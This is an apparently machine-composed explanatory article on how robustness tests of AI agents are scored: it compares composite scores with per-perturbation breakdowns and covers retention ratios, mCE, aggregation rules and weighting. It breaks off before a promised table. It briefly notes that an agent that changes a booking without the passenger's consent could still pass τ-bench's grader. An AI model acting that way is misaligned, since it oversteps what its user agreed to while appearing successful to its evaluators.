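# Composite robustness scores versus per-perturbation reporting for AI agents

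## What a robustness test measures and how its results are reported

A robustness test measures how well an AI agent keeps doing its job when conditions around it change. The tester runs the agent on a set of tasks under normal conditions, then runs it on the same tasks with a disturbance, such as a reworded request, software that stops responding, or renamed database columns. Testers can report the results as a composite score, which combines the results for all the disturbances into one number, or as a breakdown, which gives a separate result for each kind of disturbance.

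Ordinary test scores are a poor guide to robustness. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that average benchmark accuracy measures only a system's capability, and that a changed tool format or an ambiguous prompt can undermine an otherwise capable model.

### One task and four ways to disturb it

*AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes an AI agent as a large general-purpose model coupled with a loop in which the system observes its surroundings, plans, calls tools, updates its memory and checks the outcome. A tool is software the agent can operate, such as a database search. A tool call is a structured message that names the tool and fills in its arguments. Each tool comes with a list of the arguments it accepts and a plain-language description of what it does, and the model usually has little other information when choosing a tool.

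*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on tasks such as changing a flight booking. It has a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, tools that read or alter the database, an airline policy, and a language model that plays the customer. In one sample reservation, 4WQ150, a business-class passenger flies from Dallas to Los Angeles on 22 May and back on 26 May. If the passenger asks to fly out a day later, the agent has to look up the reservation, check the policy (which forbids changes to basic economy tickets, for instance), search for flights on 23 May, get the passenger's agreement and call the tool that alters the reservation. A program then compares the database with the one correct final state and checks that the agent's replies contain any facts the customer needed. The wording of the conversation doesn't otherwise affect the result. An agent that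 changed the booking without the passenger's agreement would break the policy but could still pass, a gap that Yao and colleagues acknowledge.

A perturbation is a controlled change to the agent's input, tools or environment that leaves the task solvable. Four perturbations are enough for the flight example.

The passenger can word the request differently. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each task's instructions five times. In one of their airline examples, a customer who wanted to leave after 11 AM is described as "not a morning person" before the hour is given, and three checked bags become "a few bags" before the customer gives the number. The rewritten instructions keep every fact, but an agent may miss one.

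Renaming a data field changes what an agent's tools return but not the request it is given. Rabanser and colleagues make the airline's database return flightNumber instead of flight_number. They also change a departure time from 14:00:00 to 2:00 PM and rename a tool's reservation_id parameter to reservationId. These changes would hardly slow down a human clerk, but an agent that keeps looking for the old label can fail to find the flight number.

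When a tool times out, it returns no answer. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) intercepts the agent's first tool call, returns a timeout message, and grades what the agent does next. The correct response is to try the call again. One small model made no second call in 47% of the runs it failed after temporary errors of this kind, and it often told the user to try again later. In the flight example, the reservation would stay unchanged and the task would fail.

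A misleading tool description is harder to catch. Suppose the description of the tool that alters reservations wrongly states that it works only for one-way trips. The tool still works for other trips, so an agent could complete the task by trying it. But an agent that acts on the description will tell the passenger that the change is impossible, or cancel the booking and make a new one, and either way the final database is wrong. No error message appears. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) give the lack of an error message as the reason why, for one model they examined closely, rewriting a description lowered the success rate roughly four times as much as adding or removing a whole tool. They had only about twenty cases of each edit, so the ratio is imprecise.

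These mishaps are all plausible. Zhou and colleagues tie each of their 22 perturbations to either a fault reported in a public software project or a published study. One report describes a popular agent framework that, by default, waited indefinitely for a slow tool to respond.

### Pairing clean and perturbed runs

A success rate under timeouts doesn't show how much the timeouts hurt the agent, since the tasks might be hard anyway. Testers therefore compare pairs of runs, in which the agent attempts the same task once with no perturbation and once with one thing changed. Xu and colleagues hold everything else fixed, including the software that connects the model to its tools and the program that grades the result, and so attribute any difference within a pair to the perturbation. But agents vary from run to run even when nothing changes, so a single pair may flip from success to failure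 by chance. Rabanser and colleagues run every task five times for this reason. Averaging over many pairs makes the attribution safer.

The comparison is also unfair if the perturbed version has no solution. Xu and colleagues have a second language model check that every perturbed task runs, differs from the original in exactly one way, keeps the same goal, and can still be solved. If the perturbation removes information that the agent needs, a simulated user supplies it when the agent asks.

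An audit in *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) shows why it matters to check that altered tasks can still be solved. An annotator looked at 60 tool outputs from which the testers had removed evidence, and judged whether the right answer could still be recovered from the output alone. It was at least partly recoverable in all of the lightly altered outputs, 70% of the moderately altered ones and 35% of the heavily altered ones. Zheng and colleagues take the overall rate of 68% as a sign that the failures they recorded are genuine. That seems too generous for the heavily altered outputs, because failing an impossible task shows nothing about an agent's robustness.

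A perturbation's severity, such as mild, medium or severe, is how strongly the tester applies it. When Rabanser and colleagues rename fields, their mild setting changes only the naming style. The medium setting also reformats dates and times and wraps each response in an extra layer. The severe setting does all of this and abbreviates field names, so flight_number becomes flt_no.

How often faults occur matters as much as how severe they are, and the frequency can differ widely between two columns headed "tool failures". Zhou and colleagues inject a timeout at the first call of every task. Rabanser and colleagues trigger a fault on 20% of calls, but in their published pseudocode the testing software then retries the call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70% on successive tries. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would end in a fault that the agent has to deal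 with. This may partly explain why most of their models scored near the ceiling on faults.

### From the table to the scores

The paired runs fill a table whose dimensions are agent, perturbation and severity. Zheng and colleagues tested seven models on 48 tasks, with 14 perturbations at three severities, which makes 42 cells and 2,016 perturbed runs for each model. To keep such a large table readable, testers group perturbations that act on the same part of the system, or in the same way, into a perturbation family, and average over the severities inside it. A breakdown by family therefore still contains averages. In the family where these seven models did worst, mean success was 46%, but one perturbation in that family had a mean of 14%.

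Three quantities recur in almost every test. The clean score is the share of tasks that an agent solves with no perturbation. The perturbed score is the share it solves under a stated perturbation or set of perturbations. The retention ratio relates the two:

retention ratio = perturbed score ÷ clean score

An agent that solves 80% of tasks without perturbations and 60% under timeouts has a retention ratio of 0.75. Papers report this ratio in different forms. Rabanser and colleagues cap it at 1, so an agent that does better under perturbation gets no extra credit. Xu and colleagues report the loss, which is one minus the ratio. Zhou and colleagues divide the average drop by the unperturbed score and subtract the result from one, which gives the same ratio.

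*MAGMA-Bench* (2026) uses a different measure, the share of tasks solved clean that the agent also solves under perturbation. Computing it requires paired runs. Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks clean and 75 after rewording, and 5 of those 75 are tasks it had failed clean. The retention ratio is 75/80, or 0.94. The share of clean successes kept is 70/80, or 0.88, because the five new successes no longer offset half of the ten losses. One weakness of this stricter measure is that each agent is scored on a different set of tasks, the ones it solved clean. An agent that solves only ten easy tasks clean and the same ten under perturbation gets a perfect score, so *MAGMA-Bench* advises readers to look at the plain success rate as well.

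A composite score is a single number computed from the results on several perturbation families. The formula used is called the aggregation rule, and the simplest is the mean. A breakdown lists the results for each perturbation or family separately, and an agent's profile is its row in the breakdown.

### Two agents with the same average

Consider two agents, A and B. Both are fictional, as are their scores, which give the percentage of tasks solved.

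| Agent | Clean | Rewording | Renamed fields | Timeouts | Misleading descriptions | Mean of the four families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 75 | 73 | 76 | 72 | 74 |
| B | 92 | 90 | 89 | 91 | 26 | 74 |

Agents A and B tie on the composite, but A loses between four and eight points in every family, while B loses one to three points in three families and 66 in the fourth. B copes when a tool visibly fails but does very badly when a tool's description is false. Dividing each composite score by the agent's clean score gives a retention ratio of 0.93 for A and 0.80 for B, which favours A even though B solves more tasks than A in three of the four families.

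The better agent depends on the airline. For one that writes and checks its own tool descriptions, the last column matters little, and B beats A by 15 or 16 points in each of the other three. An airline that connects its agent to tools from outside suppliers has more reason to worry, because B fails almost three tasks in four when a tool description is misleading. If all the other tasks are unperturbed, B solves more tasks in total as long as misleading descriptions affect fewer than about one task in five. This comparison counts every failure equally, but a wrongly cancelled booking may well do more harm than a request the agent could not complete.

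### The case for each format

Those who favour a composite argue that people have to choose between agents. A buyer who compares ten agents on twelve families faces 120 numbers, and one agent is unlikely to come first in every family, so the buyer must weigh strengths in some against weaknesses in others. A published aggregation rule makes these trade-offs openly and treats every agent alike, whereas a buyer skimming the table may make them by eye and differently each time. A single number also makes progress easier to follow. Rabanser and colleagues plot one overall reliability score for 15 models released over 24 months and find only small improvements, a trend that would be harder to see in a dozen separate curves. Finally, the decision to install an agent is a yes or a no, so the results have to be combined at some point.

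The practice of reporting robustness as a single number came from image recognition in the late 2010s. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) set up a standard test of classifiers on corrupted images in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Later work such as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reported one average error across 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity.

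One argument for reporting a breakdown is that it helps developers fix the agent. A developer can't tell from B's score of 74 what to fix, but can see from the 26 where to start. Zheng and colleagues tried two repairs on one model, guided by their record of where its failures began. With the tools' names disguised, adding plain aliases raised the model's score from 21 to 30 out of 30 tasks. With the user's request muddled, adding instructions on how to fill in arguments left the score at 21 out of 30. The record had suggested this result, because the model was going wrong earlier, when it chose a tool. The first result is less impressive than it looks, since the aliases largely undid the perturbation. The second is better evidence that detailed reporting can keep a developer from trying the wrong repair.

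The breakdown also lets each reader apply their own priorities. The two airlines above would weight the last column quite differently, but a composite uses weights chosen before either airline sees the result. Defenders of the composite can fairly reply that a company's marketing department has the same freedom, and may quote B's 91 and leave out the 26.

Rabanser and colleagues compute an overall score "to enable upstream comparisons across agents", but they also advise practitioners to examine the individual metrics that matter most for their own use. They leave safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have a good average.

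## From test results to one number: normalising and averaging

A tester computes a composite score from the success rates in a table of test results. The tester usually adjusts these rates for each perturbation's difficulty or the agent's baseline performance, then averages them over severities and families, losing some information at each step.

### Success rates

Even a single success rate is an average, over tasks and often over repeated runs. Suppose two agents both succeed in 60% of their runs under timeouts. The steady one solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 every time, while the erratic one solves each task in three runs out of five. An airline could give human staff the 40 tasks that the steady agent always fails, but it can't tell in advance when the erratic agent will fail. Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with a score for outcome consistency. For each task they take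 the share of runs that succeed, p, and compute (2p − 1)², then average over tasks. The steady agent scores 1, because p is always 0 or 1, and the erratic agent scores 0.04.

A success rate also counts all failures alike. Rabanser and colleagues describe two file-management agents that each complete 80% of their tasks. One fails by putting files in the wrong folder, which takes seconds to fix, while the other's failures include permanently deleting documents from a shared drive.

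### Dividing by the errors of an old network

Success rates under different perturbations are hard to compare because some perturbations are harder than others. Fog usually hides an object in a photograph more than extra brightness does, so a 60% error rate in fog may be better than a 40% error rate in bright light. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by dividing a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They introduced this measure in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) and kept the formula in the 2019 paper that replaced that one.

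Let E(c, s) be the share of images that a model labels wrongly under corruption c at severity s, and let A(c, s) be the same share for AlexNet. The model's corruption error is its total error over the five severities divided by AlexNet's:

CE(c) = [E(c, 1) + … + E(c, 5)] ÷ [A(c, 1) + … + A(c, 5)]

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50, a network from 2015, scored 76.7. SqueezeNet scored 104.4, so it did worse than AlexNet on corrupted images, although it made slightly fewer errors on clean ones (41.8% against 43.5%).

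Dividing by AlexNet's error rate changes how much each error counts. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) lists that rate for every corruption, averaged over severities. It is 0.565 on brightness and 0.923 on impulse noise, which scatters specks of the wrong colour over the image. When a model's error on brightness falls by one percentage point, its corruption error falls by 1 ÷ 0.565, or 1.77 points. The same improvement on impulse noise lowers its corruption error by 1 ÷ 0.923, or 1.08 points. One point of error on brightness thus counts about 1.6 times as much as one point on impulse noise. This weighting comes from how well a 2012 network handled each corruption, not from a judgement about which corruption matters more.

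The choice of baseline can change which model ranks first, though any baseline gives a usable score. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that "any baseline will do", even one that gets every image wrong, in which case the mCE is the plain average error. Suppose model X has error rates of 30% on brightness and 80% on impulse noise, and model Y has 36% and 72%. Y has the lower plain average, 54 to X's 55. When each error rate is divided by AlexNet's for the same corruption, X has the lower average, 70 to Y's 71. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* reports both the plain average and the mCE, which needs no extra tests and lets readers see whether the two agree.

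The normalised figures also don't show how often the model is wrong. ResNet-50 has normalised corruption errors of 57 on brightness and 83 on impulse noise. Multiplying these by AlexNet's error rates shows that ResNet-50 mislabelled about 32% of the brightened images and 77% of the noisy ones, a much wider gap than the one between the normalised figures.

### Subtracting or dividing by the clean score

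Tests of agents more often compare an agent's perturbed score with its own clean score, either by subtracting to get the points lost or by computing the retention ratio. Agents A and B tie at 74 under perturbation, but A is clearly ahead on both measures. It loses 6 points while B loses 18, and its retention ratio is 0.925, compared with 0.804 for B.

Neither measure shows how often the agent succeeds. An agent that solves 20% of tasks without perturbation and 19% with it fails about four tasks in five, but it loses only one point and has a retention ratio of 0.95, which is better than both A and B on either measure.

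Subtraction and division can also disagree with each other. Hendrycks and Dietterich published a second measure, the relative mCE, which subtracts the clean error before comparing a model with AlexNet. By this measure ResNet-50 scored 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet. They concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed between the two networks, and that ResNet-50's better mCE came mostly from its better accuracy on clean images. Combining their results with the AlexNet errors that Rusak and colleagues list makes it possible to work out the retention ratios as well:

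| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on clean images | 56.5% | 76.1% |
| Correct on corrupted images | 21.1% | 39.0% |
| Points lost | 35.4 | 37.1 |
| Retention ratio | 0.37 | 0.51 |

ResNet-50 loses slightly more points than AlexNet but keeps a much larger share of its clean successes. Whether image classifiers became more robust between 2012 and 2015 therefore depends on whether one subtracts corrupted accuracy from clean accuracy or divides the first by the second. The difference is the number of extra mistakes per hundred images that the corruption causes. The ratio is the share of a network's clean accuracy that remains, and AlexNet had less accuracy to lose. For someone choosing between the two networks for use on corrupted images, the second row of the table is the relevant one, and ResNet-50 does much better there.

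### Averaging over severities

The mCE adds up a model's errors over five severities, and many agent tests average over three. An agent that solves 90% of tasks under mild perturbation, 60% under medium and 30% under severe has the same average as one that solves 60% at every level, even though the first agent is the better choice if severe perturbations are rare where it will work.

Rusak and colleagues let trained image classifiers adapt to unlabelled test images by learning from their own predictions. For the strongest network they tried, this lowered the mCE from 28.9 to 22.0. The more robust networks gained mostly at severity levels 4 and 5, the two highest, while a weaker network also improved a good deal at lower levels. Someone using a strong classifier on images with only light haze should therefore expect a smaller improvement than the drop in mCE suggests.

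An average over severity levels has a clear meaning if each level applies more of the same change, but some benchmarks add new kinds of change at higher levels. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tests agents on scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and describes a request's perturbation level with a number, ε. At ε = 0.1, the tester swaps in synonyms, changes date formats and reorders the customer's conditions. At ε = 0.2, the tester also adds irrelevant details, corrections in the middle of the task and paraphrases. One model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 96.9% of tasks at ε = 0 and 88.1% at ε = 0.2, but these scores don't show which kind of change caused the drop. To find out, the tester would have to run each kind separately. The severe setting that Rabanser and colleagues use for data fields has the same weakness.

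Gupta did test some kinds of tool failure separately, with 80 runs each. The agents succeeded in 79 runs when tools timed out, 78 when tools returned incomplete answers, and 75 when tools rejected requests because there had been too many. With a mixture of faults, they succeeded in 77. Gupta takes this as a sign that mixed faults partly cancel each other out. A simpler explanation is that a mixture behaves like the average of its parts, since the mean of 79, 78 and 75 is 77.3. In any case, the differences amount to a few runs.

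Gupta's composite goes further and averages over everything at once. It treats the success rate as a function R(k, ε, λ), where k is the number of times in a row that the agent must solve the task, ε is the perturbation level and λ is the fault level, which sets how often tools fail. Plotted over these three scales, the success rates form a surface. The composite, which Gupta names the surface volume, is the integral of R:

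V = ∫∫∫ R(k, ε, λ) dk dε dλ

The integral adds up success over every combination of conditions, so an agent that succeeds across a wide range of them gets a high volume. ReAct, an agent design in which the model alternates between reasoning and calling tools, scored 0.900. Reflexion, which adds a step in which the model reviews its failures, scored 0.875. Gupta concludes that the simpler design is more robust.

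That conclusion rests on very little data. The perturbation and fault levels in the formula run up to 1, but the experiments stopped at 0.2. They used three perturbation levels, two fault levels and only k = 2, on 20 tasks with two models, for a total of 1,280 runs. Each of the two volumes is based on 240 runs. If the volume is roughly an average success rate over those runs, the gap of 0.025 is a difference of six successful runs, which chance could easily produce. Six combinations of conditions are too few for the precision implied by the formula. A table of the six success rates would take up hardly more space than the volume and show where each design began to fail.

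### Averaging over families: an example with agents

Rabanser and colleagues show each step from test results to a composite score for agents. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two sets of tasks. The first is 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, chosen because an earlier audit had found mistakes in many of the others. The second is GAIA, a set of 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, reading files and running code, often in many steps.

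For each model they compute three retention ratios, capped at 1: a fault ratio from runs with injected faults, an environment ratio from runs with changed data formats and tool interfaces, and a prompt ratio from runs with reworded instructions. The robustness score is their equal-weight mean:

robustness = (R_fault + R_environment + R_prompt) ÷ 3

The overall reliability score then averages robustness with two other qualities:

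reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) ÷ 3

Consistency combines the outcome consistency described above with how similar an agent's actions and costs are from run to run. Predictability measures how well the agent's stated confidence in its answers matches their correctness, and equals one minus the average squared gap between the two.

Each of the three ratios therefore makes up a third of the robustness score and a ninth of the reliability score. If a model's prompt ratio falls from 1 to 0.7, its robustness falls by 0.1 and its reliability by about 0.03. A reader who sees only the reliability score would hardly notice that the model succeeded 30% less often when prompts were reworded.

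Capping ratios at 1 probably makes some models look slightly less robust than they are. An agent that does better under perturbation has usually been lucky, and the cap removes the effect of good luck but not of bad luck. If an unaffected agent gets ratios of 0.9 and 1.1 in two tests, the average should be 1, but the cap lowers it to 0.95. With only 26 airline tasks, chance differences in two or three results are enough to move a ratio by about 0.1.

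Fault and environment ratios clustered near 1.0 on the airline tasks and stayed high on GAIA, whereas prompt ratios varied widely between models, especially on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a slightly misread request in the airline tasks still leads to one of a few valid sequences of tool calls, while on GAIA the same misreading can lead the agent to a different web search, which compounds the mistake.

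When two of the three ratios stay close to 1, the robustness score is close to (2 + R_prompt) ÷ 3. Models with prompt ratios of 0.70 and 0.95 would then score about 0.90 and 0.98. The scores rank the models correctly, but both models look robust, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.25 to 0.08.

The ratios can't really show that models cope better with genuine technical failures than with rewording, a pattern Rabanser and colleagues find counterintuitive. A high fault ratio means that the faults in this test did little harm, probably because few of them got past the software's automatic retries. Harsher faults might well have reversed the pattern. Rabanser and colleagues say that their perturbations cover only a small part of what agents meet in practice, and they call for tests that generate more varied changes.

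Safety, which they leave out of the reliability score, has a score of its own:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Severity runs from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a grave one. An agent that commits a grave violation in 1% of its tasks scores 1 − 0.01 × 1, or 0.99. If this score were averaged with three others, the agent's overall score would be 0.0025 lower than if it were perfectly safe. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat safety as a hard constraint to check separately.

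The same reasoning could apply to robustness, where an equal-weight mean lets two good ratios offset one very bad one. An agent that never recovers from a timeout but handles everything else perfectly would score 0.67. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a timeout does, which the formula doesn't take into account. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choices are subjective and that dividing by the clean score is only one way to separate reliability from ability.

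### Four ways to average

Three alternatives to the arithmetic mean give more weight to an agent's weak families. The geometric mean multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root. The harmonic mean divides n by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. The minimum uses only the lowest score. Agent A scores 75, 73, 76 and 72 in the four families, and agent B scores 90, 89, 91 and 26. The table shows their composites under each of the four rules, and how much B's composite would gain from a ten-point improvement in its weakest family or in one of its strong ones.

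| Rule | A | B | B's gain if misleading descriptions rise from 26 to 36 | B's gain if rewording rises from 90 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 74 | 74 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Geometric mean | 74 | 66 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Harmonic mean | 74 | 56 | 9.7 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 72 | 26 | 10 | 0 |

Agent A's composite hardly changes, because its scores are nearly equal. Agent B's falls from 74 to 26 as the rule becomes stricter. The last two columns show what each rule encourages a developer to do. Under the arithmetic mean, a ten-point gain in any family raises the composite by the same amount, so the developer will look for the easiest gains. Under the harmonic mean, a ten-point gain in the weakest family raises the composite about eleven times as much as the same gain in rewording.

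Unlike the others, the arithmetic mean has a plain meaning. It is the share of tasks an agent would solve if every family were equally common. A geometric mean of 66 doesn't correspond to any share of tasks. An arithmetic mean weighted by frequency suits users who know how often each disturbance occurs and lose about the same amount from every failure.

The geometric mean has a different attraction. If a tester divides each error rate by AlexNet's and then takes the geometric mean, AlexNet's errors come out as a single factor that is the same for every model:

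(E₁/A₁ × … × Eₙ/Aₙ)^(1/n) = (E₁ × … × Eₙ)^(1/n) ÷ (A₁ × … × Aₙ)^(1/n)

With a geometric mean, the order of the models doesn't depend on the baseline. Model X, with errors of 30% and 80%, has a geometric mean error of 49%, and model Y, with 36% and 72%, has 51%, so X ranks ahead whichever network's errors the tester divides by.

But the geometric mean can rank agents differently depending on whether it is applied to success rates or failure rates. Agent B's failure rates are 10, 11, 9 and 74, with a geometric mean of 16. Agent A's are 25, 27, 24 and 28, with a geometric mean of 26. B is therefore ahead on failures, where lower is better, even though A is ahead on successes by 74 to 66. This happens because the geometric mean responds most strongly to small numbers, which come from an agent's worst families when successes are counted and from its best families when failures are counted. The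 harmonic mean has the same problem. A tester who chooses either mean to penalise weak spots has to apply it to success rates, while the arithmetic mean ranks agents the same way on both.

The minimum is suitable when somebody is trying to make the agent fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich similarly define robustness to ordinary corruptions as average performance over the corruptions, and robustness to an attacker as the worst performance over small changes tailored to the model. If an airline's agent uses tools from outside suppliers, and a dishonest supplier could deliberately write a misleading description, then B's 26 is the relevant score. If the descriptions are wrong only occasionally and by accident, the minimum is far too pessimistic. It also leaves out most of the data, since B would still score 26 if it solved only 30% of the tasks in every other family.

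Other rules avoid averaging the scores, for instance by ranking the agents within each family or by demanding a minimum level in each.

### When a strict rule lets one result dominate

The arithmetic mean can hide a severe failure, but the harmonic mean can give one so much weight that the other results barely affect the score. In agent B's harmonic mean, the score of 26 already supplies 54% of the sum of reciprocals. If B solved only 1% of tasks with misleading descriptions, its composite would be 4. One more success per hundred tasks in that family, which is one of four, would almost double the composite to nearly 8.

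Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, found this happening on a public leaderboard. SWE-fficiency gives coding agents 498 tasks in which they must make real software run faster. It isn't a robustness test, but its scoring raises the same question of how to combine many results. For each task, the benchmark divides the speedup the agent achieved by the speedup an expert achieved. A ratio of 1 means that the agent matched the expert. The benchmark raises any ratio below 0.001 to 0.001, to avoid dividing by zero, and then takes the harmonic mean:

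score = 498 ÷ (sum over tasks of 1 ÷ ratio)

A task on which the agent matches the expert adds 1 to the sum, while a task at the floor of 0.001 adds 1,000. An agent that matched the expert on 497 tasks and hit the floor on one would score 498 ÷ 1,497, or 0.33, whereas an arithmetic mean would give it 0.998. Large speedups on other tasks can't make up for the failure, because beating the expert on a task, by any margin, lowers the sum by less than 1.

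Chen and colleagues calculated how much each task contributed to the sum for eight leaderboard submissions. Each submission's worst task contributed between 6.3% and 33.6%, and its ten worst contributed between 58.5% and 82.8%. The 33.6% came from the submission built on Claude Opus 4.5, which had a ratio of 0.00134 on that task. This submission had the highest score of the eight, 0.225, and would have scored about 0.34 if it had matched the expert on that task. The submission built on Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the expert on about half of its tasks but scored only 0.155.

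Chen and colleagues object that a reader can't tell whether a gap between two scores reflects hundreds of tasks or a handful. They don't object to penalising severe failures, and a patch that makes a program far slower than the expert's version may deserve a heavy penalty. To see how much the floor mattered, they raised it from 0.001 to 0.5, which cut the most that one task can add to the sum from 1,000 to 2. Six of the eight submissions changed places. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from third to first, Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from first to third, and GPT-5 dropped from second to fifth. They don't claim that 0.5 is the right value, but the choice of floor changed the ranking, and anyone who uses a harmonic or geometric mean on scores that can reach zero has to choose one.

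## Where the weights come from and how much they matter

A composite score multiplies each family's result by a weight and adds up the products. For an agent with family scores x₁ to xₙ, and weights w₁ to wₙ that sum to 1:

composite = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Testers may choose the weights, or the weights may come from the number of tests in each family. A family's effect on the ranking also depends on how much its scores differ between agents, so a family with a large weight can still have little influence.

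### Chosen weights, test counts and spread

Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026), in *StoreBench*, chose their weights openly. Their benchmark puts an agent in charge of a simulated online clothing shop for 30 to 45 days, while suppliers fail and demand shifts. The score is:

score = 0.7 × business + 0.2 × reliability + 0.1 × continuity

Business measures how much the shop's net assets grow. Reliability averages the share of orders shipped on time and the share of returns handled. Continuity is the share of 12-hour periods in which the agent was present. Raghuvanshi and colleagues say the weights "encode a judgment about what matters in store operation".

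Testers can also choose weights partly by how well they can measure each component. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, asked 37 language models to fill in workplace questionnaires in place of real employees, and scored how closely the answers resembled those of 263 people in Lithuania. Two of the five components get 25% each because they contain the least random noise. Two get 20% each because they matter most to applied researchers. Differences between demographic groups get only 10%, because the human figures are imprecise. These reasons can conflict when a component matters a lot to users but is hard to measure. But Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fixed the weights before they queried any model, so they couldn't have picked them to favour a particular result.

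A tester who takes a plain average may set its weights without thinking about them. *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 800 financial questions and averaged nine metrics. A program computes three of the metrics, such as whether the agent chose the right tools, and a language model grades the other six. As the paper points out, the graded metrics carry two-thirds of the weight because there are more of them. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008), written for people who build indices of countries, warns that equal weights on individual variables favour whichever dimension contains the most variables.

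The influence of spread follows from the formula. The gap between two agents A and B, with family scores a and b, is:

composite(A) − composite(B) = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + wₙ(aₙ − bₙ)

If every agent gets the same score in a family, that family can't affect the ranking, whatever its weight. All seven models in StoreBench were present in every period, so continuity adds exactly 0.1 to each score. The near-ceiling fault scores that Rabanser and colleagues found come close to this case. A component that doesn't separate one group of agents may still separate others. When Raghuvanshi and colleagues trained a weaker model to run the shop, its continuity score rose from 0.52 to 0.74.

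The same formula shows how much StoreBench's other two weights differ from their real influence. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 0.700 and the worst, Muse Spark 1.2, scored 0.387. Business accounts for 0.272 of the 0.313 gap, and reliability for 0.042. Business has a stated weight of 70% but produces 87% of the gap, because the models differ more in how much money they make than in how reliably they ship orders.

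Spread also depends on how testers convert results to a common scale. Cao and colleagues divide grades from 1 to 5 by 5, so the worst grade becomes 0.2 rather than 0. The graded metrics can therefore vary over only four-fifths of the range available to the computed metrics, which slightly offsets the graded metrics' extra weight.

*Ratings and Rankings: Voodoo or Science?* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013) looks for the same mismatch in six composites, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. It measures a variable's importance by how much the variance of the composite would fall, on average, if that variable were held fixed. The stated weights often differed greatly from this measured importance. Correlations between variables make the problem harder to fix, and in some cases no set of non-negative weights would have given each variable the importance the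 developers had declared.

### The weights inside AgentRobustBench

AgentRobustBench shows how test counts and spread can pull in different directions. Zhou and colleagues took 199 tasks from five existing benchmarks, each asking a model to turn a request into the right tool call. They tested 21 models: OpenAI's o4-mini and 20 smaller ones with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, two of which they had trained themselves to withstand perturbations. Their 22 types of perturbation fall into four families, named observation, action, reward and transition after the parts of a standard mathematical model of decision-making. Plainer names are easier to follow:

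- Wording (observation): typos in the request, or paraphrases of the request or of the tools' descriptions.
- Extra tools (action): a second tool with the same name as the right one, or additional tools with similar purposes.
- Misleading tool information (reward): for example, a tool whose name suggests that it is cheap, although its description lists a higher cost.
- Runtime errors (transition): an error message, such as a timeout, in reply to the first tool call.

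The published composite is the share of correct answers over all 3,522 perturbed runs, so each family's weight is its share of the runs. Wording changes and runtime errors apply to all 199 tasks. Most of the other perturbations apply only to tasks with suitable tools, and some cover only 102 tasks. The table gives the resulting weights and the average drop from the clean score across the 21 models. The last two columns come from a separate calculation on Zhou and colleagues' published results, which don't include these figures.

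| Family | Types | Runs per model | Weight | Average drop (points) | Share of variation, 20 models | Share of variation, all 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 4 | 796 | 23% | 2.7 | 20% | 15% |
| Extra tools | 6 | 836 | 24% | 15.0 | 35% | 28% |
| Misleading tool information | 6 | 696 | 20% | 40.8 | 21% | 18% |
| Runtime errors | 6 | 1,194 | 34% | 29.3 | 23% | 39% |

The perturbation family that lowers the models' performance most has the smallest weight because fewer tasks had tools that suited it. This seems to have been unintentional.

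The average drops need careful interpretation. In the two middle families, Zhou and colleagues subtract a score on a subset of tasks from a clean score on all 199, so part of the difference may come from the subset being easier or harder. Some of the scoring is also strict. In one example, the user asks for the capital of Brazil, and the testers add a tool with the abbreviated name cou_info.cap and treat it as the only right answer. A model fails if it calls the original tool, country_info.capital, which is still on the list. All 21 models scored between 4% and 14% on this type of perturbation. These low scores raise the family's average drop considerably but barely affect the ranking, because they are so close together.

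The last two columns show how much of the variation in composite scores each family produces. A family's share is:

share = weight × covariance of the family's scores with the composite ÷ variance of the composite

Runtime errors have the largest weight but produce only 23% of the variation among 20 of the models, because scores with runtime errors span a narrow range, from 29% to 50%. Scores with extra tools range more widely, from 34% to 69%, so this family produces 35% of the variation with a weight of only 24%.

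The remaining model had learned only by imitating worked examples, and it solved 2% of tasks after a runtime error. Including it raises runtime errors' share from 23% to 39% and makes them the most influential family. The weights and tests are the same in both columns, so one unusual model is enough to change which family matters most. A tester who publishes a family's weight in advance therefore can't promise how much influence that family will have.

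### One set of results, different winners

Zhou and colleagues give every run the same weight. Equal weighting could also mean giving the same weight to every type of perturbation, or to every family. Only the first row of the next table is their own. The other rows are recalculated from their published results for the top three models, all open-weight. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

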